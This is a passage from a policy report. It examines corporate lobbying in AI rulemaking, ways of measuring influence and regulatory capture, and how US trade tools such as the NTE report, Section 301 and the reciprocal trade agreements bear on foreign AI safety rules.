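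Tallberg and colleagues could identify 624 organisations, of which 119 (19%) were outside the EU. The share of foreign organisations must have been higher, because some companies based elsewhere gave an EU address. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, reported its location as Belgium and so stayed in the main sample, which excluded the 119. Adding them back hardly changed the results, and businesses outside the EU differed from other non-EU organisations in the same way that EU businesses differed from other EU organisations. Foreign and European businesses thus seem to have wanted broadly similar things, so a final rule that pleased foreign companies would probably have pleased many European ones too.

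### How much evidence business comments contain

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced companies gain by submitting more technical material than others can match. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in American AI policy. If public comments were a route to information capture, business comments should contain more evidence than other comments.

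The researchers searched the US government's official journal for notices on AI and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies out of 208 results. A docket is the official file on one proposed rule or request for information. Each of the 40 was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had 13,698 comments, some of which the researchers had to request under freedom-of-information law. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-duplicates from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the original number. They compared types of evidence in a model that covers only 26 dockets, apparently because the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

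Tran and colleagues then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared senders at equal comment length.

| Type of sender | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 |
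| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 |

Only individuals cited less research than businesses. Trade associations cited no more research than companies did (the difference of 0.13 could easily be chance), but they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations arguing in the legal terms that agencies use. If that holds abroad, a company's own submission may be less persuasive than its trade association's.

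One study of 779 organisations found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Businesses were not especially prone to citing their own work. More than half of the organisations did so at least once, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

Counting citations is a limited test, however. A company that tells an agency what a safety test costs, or why a threshold will cover the wrong models, may cite nothing and still give officials information that nobody else has. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. They could not test whether the submitted evidence influenced the final rules, because many of the dockets have not yet produced any.

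Spangher and colleagues interpret their much larger dataset differently. They found that 63% of industry's points were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' points were about legal authority, while individuals' concerns were spread over many subjects. They think this supports Wagner's theory, because American agencies have to deal with arguments about costs and legality. The two results are compatible, since a comment can discuss compliance costs at length without citing anything. But the pattern of arguments does not show that agencies gave way to them.

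### Do any datasets record a sender's home country?

Most datasets record whether a submission came from a company, an association or an individual, but not the sender's country. Aaronson and Moreno counted 106 companies and 30 business associations among Australia's 447 public submissions. An American consultation in 2024 on models whose trained parameters anyone can download had 326 commenters, including only 30 companies and nine associations. Colombia's consultation drew 73 responses, 42 of them from academics, and its form made it hard to match comments to organisations. The Australian figures show how many companies and business associations took part, but not how many were American.

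Batzdorfer and Santagiustina grouped the EU submissions they studied by country to see whether senders in neighbouring countries write alike. They found some sign of this, but the regional differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also covers the submissions' style, not their success. There appears to be no comparable dataset for the United Kingdom, Brazil or South Korea.

Tallberg and colleagues come closest to comparing foreign and domestic senders. They sorted organisations by reported headquarters and treated the 119 from outside the EU separately, but their data count a company as European if it reported an EU office. Tran and colleagues have already done the harder part of such a comparison for the United States by linking subsidiaries to their parent companies. Adding the country of each parent's headquarters would take little more effort.

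### How often governments change the text

Few studies of AI consultations compare drafts with final rules, so the best evidence on outcomes comes from American rulemaking in general. Courts there can overturn a rule if the agency did not consider the comments it received, which gives American officials a stronger legal reason to engage with comments than officials in some other countries may have.

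Spangher and colleagues studied provisions that agencies changed between draft and final rule, and the comments that addressed them. Agencies copied wording from 10.8% of the comments on modified provisions and adopted the substance of another 11.8% in their own words. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. These rates cover only comments that the researchers matched to a change and exclude comments on the many provisions that agencies left alone, so a typical commenter's chance of success is much lower. Human reviewers upheld only 80% of the cases that a model had labelled as direct copying.

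Alexander Love, a political scientist, studied the comments that agencies cite when they explain a final rule. According to Tran and colleagues, he analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that a thorough record of replies helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping its freedom to decide. A ministry's long, respectful answer to a foreign company is therefore weak evidence that the company got any of what it asked for.

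Fan and Yao extracted 12,243 obligations from the drafts of 29 EPA rulemakings and checked which ones the agency revised. It revised 69.0% of those that at least five commenters had addressed, but only 51.5% of the rest. The difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, so it may reflect the agency reworking heavily commented rules more, rather than commenters' influence. The agency was also about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters had supported as one that they had opposed.

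Most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments. Some of those changes may have followed from comments on other parts of the rule, or from private meetings. But an agency that rewrites half of its draft without much prompting will often, by chance, move in a direction that some company had requested. A researcher who looks only at successful requests will mistake some of these coincidences for influence.

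### Four ways to infer influence

Political scientists often measure a lobbyist's success by preference attainment, which is how far the final rule moved from its draft towards what the lobbyist asked for. The simplest version is a yes or no. In *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in American rulemaking, the researcher read a random sample of rules and recorded whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. A finer version places the draft, the request and the final rule on one scale:

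attainment = (draft − final rule) ÷ (draft − request)

In an invented example, a government drafts an AI rule that scores 60 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100. A foreign company asks for 20, and the final rule scores 50. The rule moved 10 of the 40 points the company wanted, so the company's attainment is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

| Invented lobbyist | Request | Attainment when the rule moves from 60 to 50 |
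|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | 20 | 25% |
| Domestic companies | 20 | 25% |
| Domestic trade association | 40 | 50% |
| Consumer group | 80 | −50% |

The company's 25% score does not show how much influence it had if domestic companies asked for the same cut. They also score 25%, and the result would be the same if officials had listened only to them or had changed their minds for other reasons. The trade association scores twice as high for the same final rule because it asked for less. A company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it needs, which lowers its score without making it less influential.

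The measure can also miss influence. If the consumer group would otherwise have persuaded officials to raise the rule to 70, the foreign company's lobbying lowered it by 20 points rather than 10. If the company had already talked officials down from 80 to 60 before they published the draft, the measure would miss the company's biggest success. This second problem is serious for AI rules because companies meet officials long before a consultation opens. The scores also depend on judgment, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a year's delay is a bigger concession than a narrower definition.

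Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the wording is unusual. If a final rule contains a distinctive sentence that first appeared in one association's submission, officials probably took it from there, directly or through someone else. CCIA's submission on Korea's decree can be checked this way because it proposed replacement text. But both sides may have copied an international standard, or officials may have circulated the sentence privately before the association adopted it. Several associations with the same members may also submit the same paragraph. And an official who had already decided to make a change may borrow a company's wording because it is well drafted.

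With process tracing, researchers reconstruct the order of events from dated drafts, meeting notes, internal emails and interviews. They look for evidence they would expect only if the lobbying had mattered. A memo in which an official recommends a higher threshold and gives a company's argument as the reason would be strong evidence. A draft from before the first meeting that already contained the higher threshold would count heavily against the company's influence. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* applies a simple form of this logic to American rules. If a draft ignores a concern, activists raise it and the final rule addresses it, their pressure may have mattered. The order of events rules out some other explanations, but not all of them.

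Documents can mislead when their writers have something to gain. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law under which the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to be increasingly inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one person with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. The same caution applies when a trade association tells its members that it has won a concession.

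The fourth method compares the country where the company lobbied with a similar one where it did not. In the invented example, a second country also starts with a draft at 60, but no foreign company lobbies there, and its final rule stands at 52. The rule fell by 10 points in the first country and by 8 in the second, so the best estimate of the foreign companies' effect is 2 points. Domestic pressure, economic worries or a change of political mood could explain the other 8.

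Suitable comparison countries are hard to find. Large technology companies and their associations lobby in most places that are writing AI rules, and they probably try hardest where they expect to succeed. Governments also borrow from one another, so a country that no company has lobbied may still copy a concession made in Brussels. If it does, using it as the comparison will understate the companies' influence. Comparing provisions within one law can help. If foreign companies lobbied on the compute threshold but ignored the labelling duty, and officials loosened both by the same amount, the lobbying is unlikely to be the main cause.

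### When does influence amount to capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes its regulator to persistently serve the industry at the public's expense. Each part of this definition needs its own evidence. A single concession does not show persistence. A change that a company wanted may also have been good for the public, for instance if the draft was unworkable. And a regulator may favour an industry for reasons unrelated to the industry's efforts.

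Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the 2013 book he edited with Moss, that a match between a rule and a group's wishes does not show that the group captured the regulator. Many studies have found that regulators' decisions correlate with what the industry wanted, but few can exclude other explanations. The regulator may have been representing the public it answers to. It may have had good reasons to consider some companies' circumstances, or the public and the industry may have had the same interest on that point. Carpenter concludes that researchers studying capture have accepted rather weak evidence.

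In their introduction to the book, Carpenter and Moss discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi's account of American limits on cotton dust in factories. Viscusi noted that large companies stopped asking for changes once they complied with the limits, and concluded that they valued the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. That is plausible, and it resembles the argument that strict AI rules would protect the largest developers. But the limits may instead have survived through inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public supported them.

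Researchers have no agreed measure of capture either. An article in ProMarket, an online publication about business and politics, lists the lack of metrics, and of qualified people to apply them without bias, among the obstacles to preventing capture. The Tobin Project, the American research organisation behind Carpenter and Moss's book, treats capture as a matter of degree and considers full capture rare, if it occurs at all. Showing that foreign companies had captured an AI regulator would therefore require evidence from a series of decisions that the regulator kept favouring them at the public's expense because of their efforts. Most AI rules are too new to have produced such a series.

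## How does a foreign AI rule become a trade dispute?

American companies' trade complaints about foreign rules follow a yearly cycle. USTR collects them each October and publishes its National Trade Estimate (NTE) report by the end of March. American negotiators then raise some of the entries with the governments concerned. If talks fail, USTR can open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate, often with tariffs, against foreign practices it finds unfair.

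By late 2026 the United States had threatened tariffs over digital taxes and platform laws and imposed them over forced labour. The US Trade Representative listed the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier in its 2025 and 2026 reports, but none of the best-known tariff threats or Section 301 cases was based on an AI safety rule.

### How companies file a complaint

The cycle starts with a notice in the US government's official journal. USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) lists 14 categories of barrier, and an AI rule could fit several of them. Testing and labelling requirements count as technical barriers, as do national standards that differ from international ones. "Restrictive technology requirements" fall under services, limits on training models with copyrighted work could fall under intellectual property, and a tender that favours local AI suppliers falls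 under government procurement.

Anyone may comment. USTR asks commenters to name the law, describe the problem and estimate how much American exports or investment would grow if the foreign government removed the barrier. The estimate goes into one of four bands, from less than $25 million to more than $500 million. Commenters may mark business information as confidential, and the public then sees a version without it. USTR promises to consider the comments when it chooses entries for the report, and it keeps whatever it leaves out for possible use in later negotiations.

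Associations tailor their filings to USTR's report. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025), from an American business group, go country by country, as the report does, with about 16 pages on the EU, 18 on India and four on Korea. The International Center for Law & Economics filed only on the EU, naming the AI Act as a barrier alongside the Digital Markets Act and the EU's data-protection law. It estimated that each law directly costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. These are compliance costs, whereas USTR asks about lost exports, and a company may spend heavily on compliance without selling less.

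For the 2027 report, CCIA listed 778 barriers in 76 countries, up from 516 in 61 a year earlier, so the average rose from about eight per country to ten. These totals are a poor measure of how fast governments are adding restrictions, because CCIA counts proposed measures as well as enacted ones and keeps adding to what it looks for. In both years it announced new categories covering satellites, submarine cables and imports of computer equipment.

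In its 2026 filing, CCIA singled out new digital taxes and changes to copyright law that limit AI training. Two other groups filed for the 2027 report a day later. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a coalition that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, wrote about eight markets, including Brazil and the EU. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote about rules that it considers attacks on American companies. None of the headings in ITIF's filing concerns AI safety.

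### What USTR listed about AI in 2026

USTR (2026) sent the finished report to the president and Congress on 31 March. Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes much of what the report contains, counted its digital entries. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, gives these totals:

| Type of foreign policy | Jurisdictions that USTR listed |
|---|---|
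| Limits on sending data abroad | 34 |
| Competition rules for digital markets | 9 |
| Digital services taxes or equivalents | 8 |
| Payments to local news or content producers | 6 |
| AI policies | 6 |

USTR's AI entries cover the EU and five other jurisdictions. St. Louis names three of those five and writes that USTR listed them "largely" to oppose attempts to develop local AI industries.

| Jurisdiction | What USTR objected to | Kind of policy |
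|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act | Safety and transparency duties |
| Japan | Subsidies for domestic AI and for computing infrastructure under national control | Industrial subsidy |
| South Korea | Terms of public tenders for AI infrastructure | Procurement |
| Ecuador | Rules that favour domestic suppliers | Procurement |

The complaint about Korea by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) is typical. *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reported that USTR had added a section on AI infrastructure. USTR cited a May 2025 tender for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and said the science ministry had restricted the bidding. In Ecuador, according to América Economía's account of USTR's 2025 report, public bodies had to buy AI services through the state telecoms company.

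Only one of the four named entries is therefore about safety, though the word "largely" leaves room for another among the two jurisdictions that St. Louis does not name. A headline count of "AI barriers" mixes safety rules with other measures, but the host country gives up different things by removing them. If Korea opens its tenders to American suppliers, it gives up some support for its own industry, and American companies gain sales. The EU would also give up a protection for the public if it dropped a testing duty.

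Rules on data and copyright also affect AI developers, who need training material, but many of these rules apply far beyond AI, and St. Louis counts data rules separately. Limits on sending data abroad exist in 34 jurisdictions, up from 27 a year earlier, and are probably a larger practical concern for many technology companies than the AI Act. When the report came out, CCIA (2026) welcomed USTR's attention to digital taxes, platform rules, data localisation, restrictions on cloud services, local content quotas and payments for news, but did not mention AI safety rules.

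### Did USTR copy industry's list?

Public Citizen made two maps to show how closely USTR's 2026 report follows companies' wishes. The first is based on technology associations' comments for the report, which objected to hundreds of digital rules in more than 60 jurisdictions. The second shows the digital policies that USTR then listed, which covered 76 countries, up from 65 the year before. The entry for Pakistan shows five kinds of policy that USTR listed and the six industry groups that had complained about them. Public Citizen calls this "a direct throughline" from industry's demands to American trade policy.

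The overlap makes a link likely. USTR asked for the comments, promised to consider them and then published many of the same complaints. CCIA takes the opposite view of whether this is good, but agrees that such filings matter. However, a match between two long lists is weak evidence that a complaint led to any single entry. Suppose USTR would have listed 100 digital policies without reading any comments, and associations complained about 300 policies, including 90 of those 100. Nine in ten entries would match an industry complaint even though the complaints had changed nothing.

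USTR also gets information from other government agencies and American embassies, and many entries carry over from one year to the next. The maps show that USTR listed digital policies in more countries than the "more than 60" jurisdictions in the associations' comments, which suggests that industry's comments were not the only source. The additional listings may come from embassies, earlier reports or commenters outside the technology industry. Lobbying may still have contributed to them, because a company can complain directly to an embassy without leaving anything in the public file.

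The government's own priorities also shape the report. According to Agri-Pulse, an American farm-policy news service, the phrase "excess capacity" appears 137 times in the 2026 report, up from 26 in the previous one, and mentions of forced labour more than doubled. The administration was opening tariff investigations into both subjects at the time.

American technology associations' success in opposing foreign rules seems to depend heavily on who is president. They opposed many of the same rules under both Biden and Trump, but St. Louis writes that the Biden administration moved away from treating public-interest rules as trade barriers and that the Trump administration reversed this.

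Opponents can take part too. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, filed in the same docket as CCIA's, called the report a value judgment about which policies the United States supports. USTR listed the AI Act despite the group's objection to listing rules that do not openly discriminate against American companies.

### From an entry to talks and threats

An entry in the report has no legal force, but a foreign government can learn from it what American officials may ask for. Its importance depends on how the president uses it. In April 2025 Donald Trump held up the report, calling it a "special book", as he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. Governments that wanted lower tariffs then had reason to read their own chapters closely.

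Not every entry in the report becomes a demand. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) compared the report's chapter on Canada with an August 2026 interview with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Asked about rules that make streaming services promote Canadian and French-language material, Greer played down the cultural side and stressed the money the services have to pay. The institute, which argues for Canadian control over digital policy, found this much softer than what USTR had written five months earlier.

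Trade talks also link largely unrelated subjects. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, describes how the US Commerce Secretary called on the EU to roll back digital rules in return for a steel and aluminium deal. In May 2026, when the EU provisionally agreed to remove import duties on American goods, USTR welcomed the step but said that Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). These are rules or practices, other than customs duties, that make it harder for foreign companies to sell.

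In August 2025, shortly before South Korea's president visited Washington, Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets regulations. He also threatened to restrict their access to American chips. He did not mention AI rules. He later threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital services taxes.

Giardini tried to measure whether such pressure works by comparing entries in the Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, before and after a US memorandum of February 2025 that criticised foreign digital rules. The total fell only 4%, from 2,428 in the eight months before the memorandum to 2,328 in the eight months after, but the fall was much larger in the areas Washington cared about most. Measures on direct digital taxes dropped by more than half, and new limits on data flows dropped by about a quarter. Canada withdrew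 its 3% digital tax in June 2025 to keep negotiations going, which is much more direct evidence that pressure works than the counts are.

Giardini found only a limited effect on AI rules, mainly in cooperation deals with Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom that include general language on pro-innovation AI policies. The only example Giardini gives from domestic law is that the British government reportedly delayed its AI bill to align with the United States. Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused any of these trends, and counts covering eight months cannot separate it from other causes. The counts would also miss any plan that a government dropped before publishing it.

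### How the Supreme Court changed the threat

Trump had based the reciprocal tariffs on a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in an emergency. The law was useful for threats because the president could announce a tariff against any country, for almost any stated reason, without a prior investigation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs.

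The president ended those tariffs and imposed a temporary surcharge on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act. In May the US trade court ruled against that surcharge too, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade-promotion agency. The main powers that remain are narrower:

| Power | What the government has to find | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A serious international payments problem | At most 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
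| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports of a product threaten national security | An investigation by the Commerce Department comes first |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce | An investigation by USTR comes first, usually lasting up to a year |

Section 301 is the only natural fit for a dispute over an AI rule. Section 122 concerns balance-of-payments problems, which are unrelated to AI regulation, and Section 232 concerns the imported goods themselves. A president who is angry about a foreign compute threshold can threaten a tariff in a social media post, but to impose it under Section 301, officials must investigate, consult the other government and publish their reasons. These steps give that government time to negotiate.

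However, the legal test under Section 301 is not demanding, because USTR can find a practice "unreasonable" even if it breaks no trade agreement. USTR can open an investigation on its own initiative or in response to a petition, in which case it must decide within 45 days whether to open one. USTR also chooses which goods to target, and they need not come from the industry in dispute. A tariff over an AI law could fall on cars, cheese or coffee, and exporters of those goods would then press their own government to give way.

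A tariff can put far more money at stake than the disputed AI rule does. If a country exports goods worth $20 billion a year to the United States, a 10% tariff could mean $2 billion a year in duties. American importers pay these to their own government, but the exporting country will lose money too as importers demand lower prices or buy elsewhere. Its finance ministry may well conclude that one clause in an AI law is not worth that loss, even if the clause is good policy.

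### What the Section 301 cases are about

The case that came closest to digital regulation concerned Brazil. USTR opened it in July 2025, and it covered digital trade, electronic payments, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation, among other subjects. Giardini noted that it examined Brazil's online content rules in particular. USTR found that some of Brazil's practices were open to retaliation and took action in July 2026. According to C4IP's *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026), the findings on intellectual property covered slow patent examination and weak enforcement against counterfeiting. C4IP then asked USTR to include the findings in the next NTE report. Complaints can thus move from the report to an investigation and from an investigation back into the report.

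Filings can also be reused in other trade cases. In January 2026 American investors in Coupang, which runs South Korea's largest online store, petitioned USTR to investigate the Korean authorities' treatment of the company after a large leak of customer data. The case file includes an exhibit of comments that the Consumer Technology Association, an American trade body, had written for the NTE report. The comments covered AI among other topics, but the petition was about the treatment of Coupang.

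Several groups have called for a case against the EU's digital laws. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) focuses on the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms without waiting for them to break competition law. In its October filing, ITIF more cautiously recommended a narrow investigation only if negotiations fail, with remedies that would spare the wider trade relationship. ICLE's complaint covered the AI Act, but ICLE made it for the NTE report, which carries no penalty.

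The largest use of Section 301 in 2026 was unrelated to digital rules. USTR opened investigations of excess industrial capacity and of goods made with forced labour, the second covering 60 jurisdictions. The accounting firm BDO's *International Trade Policy Developments Report Q1 2026* (2026) said these were widely seen as an attempt to restore some of the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down. In July the United States imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on the 60 jurisdictions. Stratfor's *New U.S. Section 301 Tariffs Keep EU Duties Within Agreed Ceiling* (2026) reported that the EU got the lower rate because it bans imports made with forced labour.

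If BDO's reading is right, a government's official ground for a tariff can differ from its reason for wanting the tariff. The United States could therefore keep a tariff over forced labour and offer to lower it in return for a looser AI law, and only forced labour would appear in the legal record. The lack of a case about AI safety is good evidence that no such dispute has gone through the formal procedure, but weaker evidence that the subject never comes up in negotiations.

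### When does a rule discriminate?

American complaints about digital rules usually allege discrimination. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) make the most developed version of this argument in *Comments of ITIF*, which asks USTR to give "non-tariff attacks" their own section of the report. They define these as rules that a government presents as neutral but designs or enforces so that they fall almost entirely on American firms. A legislature can do this without mentioning nationality by setting a size threshold just above the largest local company, basing fines on worldwide turnover, or telling its regulator which cases to pursue. Balbontin and Nagrath add that the cost comes out of American companies' research budgets and so helps their Chinese competitors.

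Groups that say foreign rules discriminate against American companies have some good examples. A Brazilian bill on digital markets would apply only to companies with revenue above 5 billion reais (about $900 million) in Brazil or 50 billion reais worldwide. Brazil's government expected it to cover five to ten companies, and ITIF says these are mostly American. In May 2026, Canada's regulator raised the share of Canadian revenue that large streaming services must spend on local content from 5% to 15% and cut the requirement for Canadian broadcasters. After American objections, the government ordered a review and later promised public money in place of the original 5%.

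In the Canadian example, the broadcasters' requirement fell from between 30% and 45% to 25%, which was still higher than the one for streaming services. ITIF replies that broadcasters can largely meet theirs with programmes they already make. Whether the rule favours Canadian companies depends on how much extra each group would have to spend, which the percentages alone don't show.

ITIF counts $21.7 billion in penalties that foreign governments imposed on American technology companies between 2018 and July 2026, but that total does not show what other companies paid for similar conduct. ITIF also found that the Korean competition authority's average fine on American firms from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times its average fine on Korean ones, and the gap remained when it left out cases about abuse of a dominant position. A comparable CCIA study, which adjusted for how much business each company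 did, found a gap of four to seven times. Adjusting for size thus seems to remove much of the difference. The rest could be due to bias or to more serious offences by American companies.

Critics of the discrimination argument start from market share. The Canadian Shield Institute points out that American firms dominate the digital economy so heavily that ordinary Canadian policies, such as taxing platforms or protecting government data, look like discrimination. Similarly, if most of the companies that train the largest AI models are American, any rule for those models will fall mostly on American companies, whatever legislators intended. Avoiding that effect would mean leaving the largest suppliers unregulated because of where they come from.

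A better test is whether the line a government draws matches the risk it says it is worried about. The World Trade Organization (WTO) applied a similar test under its agreement on technical barriers to trade. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, which it said would keep young people from starting to smoke. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which American companies made. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the United States because menthol, like clove, makes smoking easier to start, so the aim could not justify the exemption. Under the ruling, a heavier burden on foreign suppliers breaks the agreement only if it comes from something other than a legitimate distinction between products.

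The same question applies to a compute threshold. If a government exempted a domestic model as capable and as widely used as the foreign models it regulated, the exemption would resemble the one for menthol. A rule that covered every model above the threshold, including any that a domestic company trained later, would be much easier to defend. CCIA's complaint about Korea fits neither case well, because the model it said would escape the threshold, DeepSeek-V3, is Chinese, and Korea would have gained no obvious advantage for its own companies. The example is better evidence that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability than that Korea meant to single out American companies.

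The WTO also gives governments a way to object without making threats. Members notify each other of draft technical regulations that may affect trade, and any member can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee on technical barriers. The committee discusses the concern but does not rule on it, so a government that wants a ruling has to start a formal dispute. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a robot or a medical device that contains AI than to a model offered over the internet, which is closer to a service. Formal disputes have also lost much of their force, because a losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments to it. The European Parliament (2026) still cited the WTO's non-discrimination rules in a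 resolution on AI and trade, but a host country that relies on them has little protection if the United States prefers to act under Section 301.

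## Can trade agreements limit what regulators may ask of AI developers?

Trade agreements can limit AI regulators to some degree, because governments can use them to promise not to adopt certain kinds of rules. Since 2025, several smaller economies have promised the United States not to discriminate against American digital services. Some older agreements contain a source-code clause, which bars governments, with some exceptions, from requiring access to software source code or algorithms. The most disputed example is Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. Negotiators wrote these provisions to address other problems, so their effect on AI safety rules depends heavily on how lawyers interpret a few words.

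### What the reciprocal trade agreements promise

The Trump administration calls its new bilateral deals Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. The other country gets lower American tariffs on some goods and makes commitments in return, including on digital policy. In *The New Containment Doctrine*, the Washington think tank CSIS found nearly identical digital language across these deals. One clause rules out digital services taxes "that discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". Another commits the country to "refraining from measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products distributed digitally.

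The words "in law or in fact" appear only in the tax clause, where they cover a tax that is neutral on paper but falls mainly on American firms. The wider clause doesn't specify whether unequal effects are enough to violate it. If they are, almost any compute threshold could break the promise, because thresholds fall mostly on American developers. If a violation requires treating foreign firms worse than comparable local ones, a threshold that applies to everybody would be allowed. CSIS thinks the clauses are aimed at laws like the EU's Digital Markets Act, and that the vague wording gives Washington wide latitude to define a violation.

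Malaysia's agreement adds that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest". CSIS found no such reservation in the other agreements and infers that American negotiators tightened the language after the Malaysian agreement. But Cambodia signed on the same day as Malaysia without the reservation, so Malaysia may have bargained for it. It is unclear how much the reservation protects Malaysia, because an American official could argue that it permits only regulation that doesn't discriminate.

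### Which agreements are in force?

By spring 2026 the United States had signed agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). The United States had also announced frameworks, or outline deals, with nine other partners, including the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. CSIS found binding versions of the digital clauses in the agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia.

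A signed agreement does not bind either side until both complete their legal procedures. Argentina's takes effect 60 days later, according to *Trade Agreement Updates* (Walczyk, 2026), and El Salvador's takes effect five days after both governments give notice, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. CSIS reported that none of the six agreements had taken effect when it wrote, some time after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Guatemala's was due to start once temporary American tariffs lapsed in late July, according to *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline* (Lopez, 2026). It is unclear whether it or any of the others has since taken effect.

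These countries had made concessions to reduce tariffs that the court then ruled unlawful, so they lost part of what they had been promised and had a reason to delay. New tariffs, however, give them a reason to go ahead. In November 2026 USTR announced duties on 14 trading partners over excess industrial capacity, and Malaysia was still negotiating to keep its total rate at or below 19%, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026).

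### Why do smaller economies accept these clauses?

CSIS argues that the clauses suit countries with little digital trade. Such a country gives up some freedom to regulate later in exchange for immediate tariff relief on its farm or consumer goods. Indonesia, with a GDP of about $1.4 trillion, was the largest economy to have accepted them. Larger economies have resisted. Brazil kept pursuing its digital markets bill despite the threat of tariffs, and the European Commission said its platform laws were not part of trade negotiations.

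Economic size may not be the whole explanation. The smaller signatories mostly promised not to adopt laws they had not yet written, whereas Brazil and the EU would have had to abandon bills or laws with domestic supporters. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations. CSIS's examples also concern taxes and platform rules, and a government might defend an AI safety rule more or less firmly than those.

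None of the six signatories is a major developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The clauses could still discourage these governments from copying the EU's AI Act, but they would not stop companies from applying EU requirements worldwide for convenience. The agreements leave enforcement vague, according to CSIS. A signatory that adopted a disputed AI law would probably have more to fear from new American tariffs than from a court.

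### What the USMCA's source-code clause forbids

Article 19.16, as given in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" the source code of software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software or products that contain it. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem" or obtain a result.

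The article protects only software owned by "a person of another Party", meaning a person or company from one of the other two countries. The United States may therefore demand an American developer's code on terms that Canada may not. An American law that covered every developer would conflict with the article only where it applied to a Canadian or Mexican owner, such as Cohere. Critics who warn that the USMCA prevents the United States from regulating American AI companies often leave out this limit.

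Under an exception in the second paragraph, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code or algorithm and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that handing over the code in this way does not harm its status as a trade secret.

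The chapter also does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry that buys an AI system can demand the code in its contract. It also excludes information that a government holds, including measures on how the government collects it. This second exclusion would leave Article 19.16 with almost no effect on regulators if it covered anything they ask companies to submit, as a regulator might argue.

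The article on data transfers allows restrictions "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", under certain conditions. Article 19.16 has no equivalent exception. A government could still rely on the USMCA's general exceptions, which are borrowed from the WTO's agreement on services and cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would have to show that its measure was necessary, and the government challenging it would point to less intrusive ways of checking a model. There is also a national security exception, which BSA calls "self-judging", meaning that each government decides for itself when it applies.

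### Four things a safety regulator might ask for

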